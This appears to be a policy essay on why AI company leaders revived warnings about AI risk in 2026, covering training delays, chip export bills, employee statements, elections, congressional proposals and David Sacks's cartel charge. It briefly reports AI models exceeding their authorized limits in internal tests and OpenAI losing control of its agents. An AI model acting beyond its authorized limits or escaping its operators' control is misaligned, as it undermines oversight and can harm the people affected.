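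Both companies delayed their own models in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

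Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a typical lead. But smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and OpenAI had already paused. Anthropic's own trial waiting period is only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require one four to six times as long.

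Both companies delayed particular projects but kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. It isn't clear that either company is improving its models more slowly overall.

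Outside evaluators may also see less than Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praised the commitment but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Who kept talking about a race

Jensen Huang never changed his message. "America must win the global AI competition," he wrote to Congress in early December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). Zuckerberg published his essay on accelerating American innovation and slowing rivals in August, weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Neither man had warned of extinction in 2023, but employees of Zuckerberg's company signed "Pacing the Frontier".

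Altman and Amodei also kept parts of the race argument. Altman and Brockman wrote in their November post that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and listed national security among its benefits, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead. He called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. In a 2026 paper about competition with China, Anthropic had urged the United States "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". In his second essay, Amodei supported three export bills that OpenAI also backed. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

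This substantially revises the entente strategy of 2024, which combined chip restrictions with rapid scaling by democracies. Amodei still supported the restrictions but now wanted slower scaling. The new combination is more consistent because the restrictions can lengthen America's lead, and a slowdown uses some of that lead for safety. Bessent's objection is much weaker against this plan than against a pause with no restrictions on China.

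It is still awkward to ask Beijing for cooperation while trying to deny it chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticized Amodei's similar proposal from earlier in 2026 for treating universal participation as a distant hope, even though he often compared AI to nuclear weapons. Chinese state media could easily call such a plan containment, since one of the plan's aims is to limit China's AI industry. But rivals can cooperate on narrow dangers without trusting each other, and in September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

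Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, thinks a slowdown wouldn't need China's consent. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) called the race argument "a self-serving con". He wrote that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by training their models on the output of American ones, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. Hyams is on the board of a super PAC that supports AI rules, and he may underestimate what Chinese companies could do alone, since Axios described open Chinese models as closing the gap. But if much of their progress does depend on American models, American companies also help them by racing ahead.

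### New evidence of danger

If Altman stopped asking for licensing because AI had seemed safe in use, he should have become more worried when OpenAI lost control of its agents, regardless of who was president. He became more worried within days, which supports the view that leaders sincerely changed their minds.

The public record only partly supports this account. In November 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and discussed whether the whole field might need to slow down. So the idea wasn't new to Altman in July 2026, but he was now raising it on Capitol Hill and supporting a request to the government. The attack probably made him more worried, but it also made the danger much easier to explain to officials and much harder for OpenAI to avoid discussing.

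OpenAI also had to explain its own failure, and the attack looks less like one company's negligence if the whole industry is moving too fast. Amodei could have gained from blaming his main rival, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as the failure of one company, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

The new evidence explains Amodei's change better than Altman's. Amodei had never stopped warning, but he reversed his view on slowing down and cited specific events as his reasons.

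### Employees and voters

The employees' statement might look like a revolt that forced executives to act. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), preserves the list of signatories from the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. That almost a quarter withheld their names suggests that some feared consequences at work or elsewhere.

But Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan signed the statement too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Much of the pressure may therefore have come from executives, acting with employees to influence Washington. Coxon's resignation in September was a clearer case of an employee pressuring his company. His warning went viral and prompted Amodei's first essay, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Amodei didn't mention him when he gave his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

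Voters were worried too. More than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November's midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is a high share for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but it combines concern about AI with concern about data centers, so it includes people angry about electricity bills as well as people afraid of extinction. The poll also took place seven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so some voters may have been reacting to the warnings.

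The public already supported AI rules in 2024. Almost 80 percent of voters in a YouGov poll that year favored California's SB 1047, but OpenAI still opposed the bill. By 2026, voters also seemed to care enough about AI to base their votes on it.

If pressure from employees and voters brought the warnings back, leaders seem to have retreated from them earlier more to adapt to the politics of the time than because their beliefs had changed. They would have said less about the danger when officials wanted optimism and more when the public became frightened. Voters also gave companies a commercial reason to speak, since angry voters can elect people who block data centers.

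### A change in Congress

Congress gave the companies another reason to speak up. In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill about AI's most catastrophic risks. In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed putting independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to take up the subject.

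None of this made a new law likely before the election. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

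On November 3, Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Amodei published his outline for a law on November 30. Support for chip controls had also grown.

Amodei's second essay was well timed to influence the new Congress. His first came 52 days before the election, and Altman had spoken up even earlier. Neither could have known the result, but they may have expected the Democrats to do well, much as leaders in 2024 may have expected Trump to win. The political explanation is therefore still plausible if it means that companies adapt to whoever may soon have power over them. But a company trying only to please Trump would not have supported a slowdown after he called it a conspiracy.

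OpenAI's actions in the states make its support for new laws less convincing. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was preparing safeguards that no law yet required, such as a formal policy on disclosing serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company didn't have such a policy yet. Reporting incidents would not replace outside audits, so the planned policy doesn't answer Bores's complaint. A company that sincerely preferred one federal law might also oppose state audits, but it would have to accept a period without mandatory audits until Congress acted.

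### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI czar but still co-chaired the president's technology council, wrote in September 2026 that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending" they needed permission. He had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier. Now he accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel", and to replace product liability, the law under which people can sue over dangerous products, with a system of regulatory approval. He suggested that their real worry was the "massive product-liability exposure" they would face after a damaging cyberattack.

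The companies answer his first point by saying that one company can't safely slow down alone. They partly disproved this by pausing and delaying their work that autumn. But six weeks of delay is far easier for a company to bear than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, so their argument still holds for a long slowdown.

Sacks was partly right about antitrust law. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", and an agreement among rivals to limit their products can hurt customers even if everyone means well. That is a good reason for a government to set the limits. OpenAI's November proposal relies on agreement among the companies, so it is more open to the charge of being a cartel than Amodei's proposed law.

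Amodei's second essay rejects the liability protection that Sacks accused AI companies of seeking. Amodei wrote that complying with AI rules "should not protect AI companies from liability", in a passage Zvi quotes, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A company trying to escape lawsuits and state rules would not ask for this. The accusation fits OpenAI better, because in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state safety laws for companies that volunteered for federal testing. Sacks's argument also assumes that a damaging attack is likely enough to worry the companies, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

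A slowdown could also protect the leading company's commercial position. If one company is three months ahead and a law makes every company wait an extra two months between models, the leader stays three months ahead. Amodei wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could therefore favor a slowdown out of both fear and self-interest. If so, commercial pressure may explain why company leaders stopped giving warnings and why they later resumed them, since a company that feared losing ground in 2025 could support rules that protected its position in 2026.

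Stock prices give mixed evidence on whether the warnings helped business. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's first essay, while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares. After his second, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have liked the prospect of common rules, but Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software with its own, and shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

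In September Altman postponed OpenAI's own share offering until 2027, citing safety. The delay was a financial sacrifice only if investors were eager to buy, since weak demand would have made waiting convenient anyway. By November OpenAI had cut the target for its private funding round by at least a third, which suggests that investors were less eager than it had hoped.
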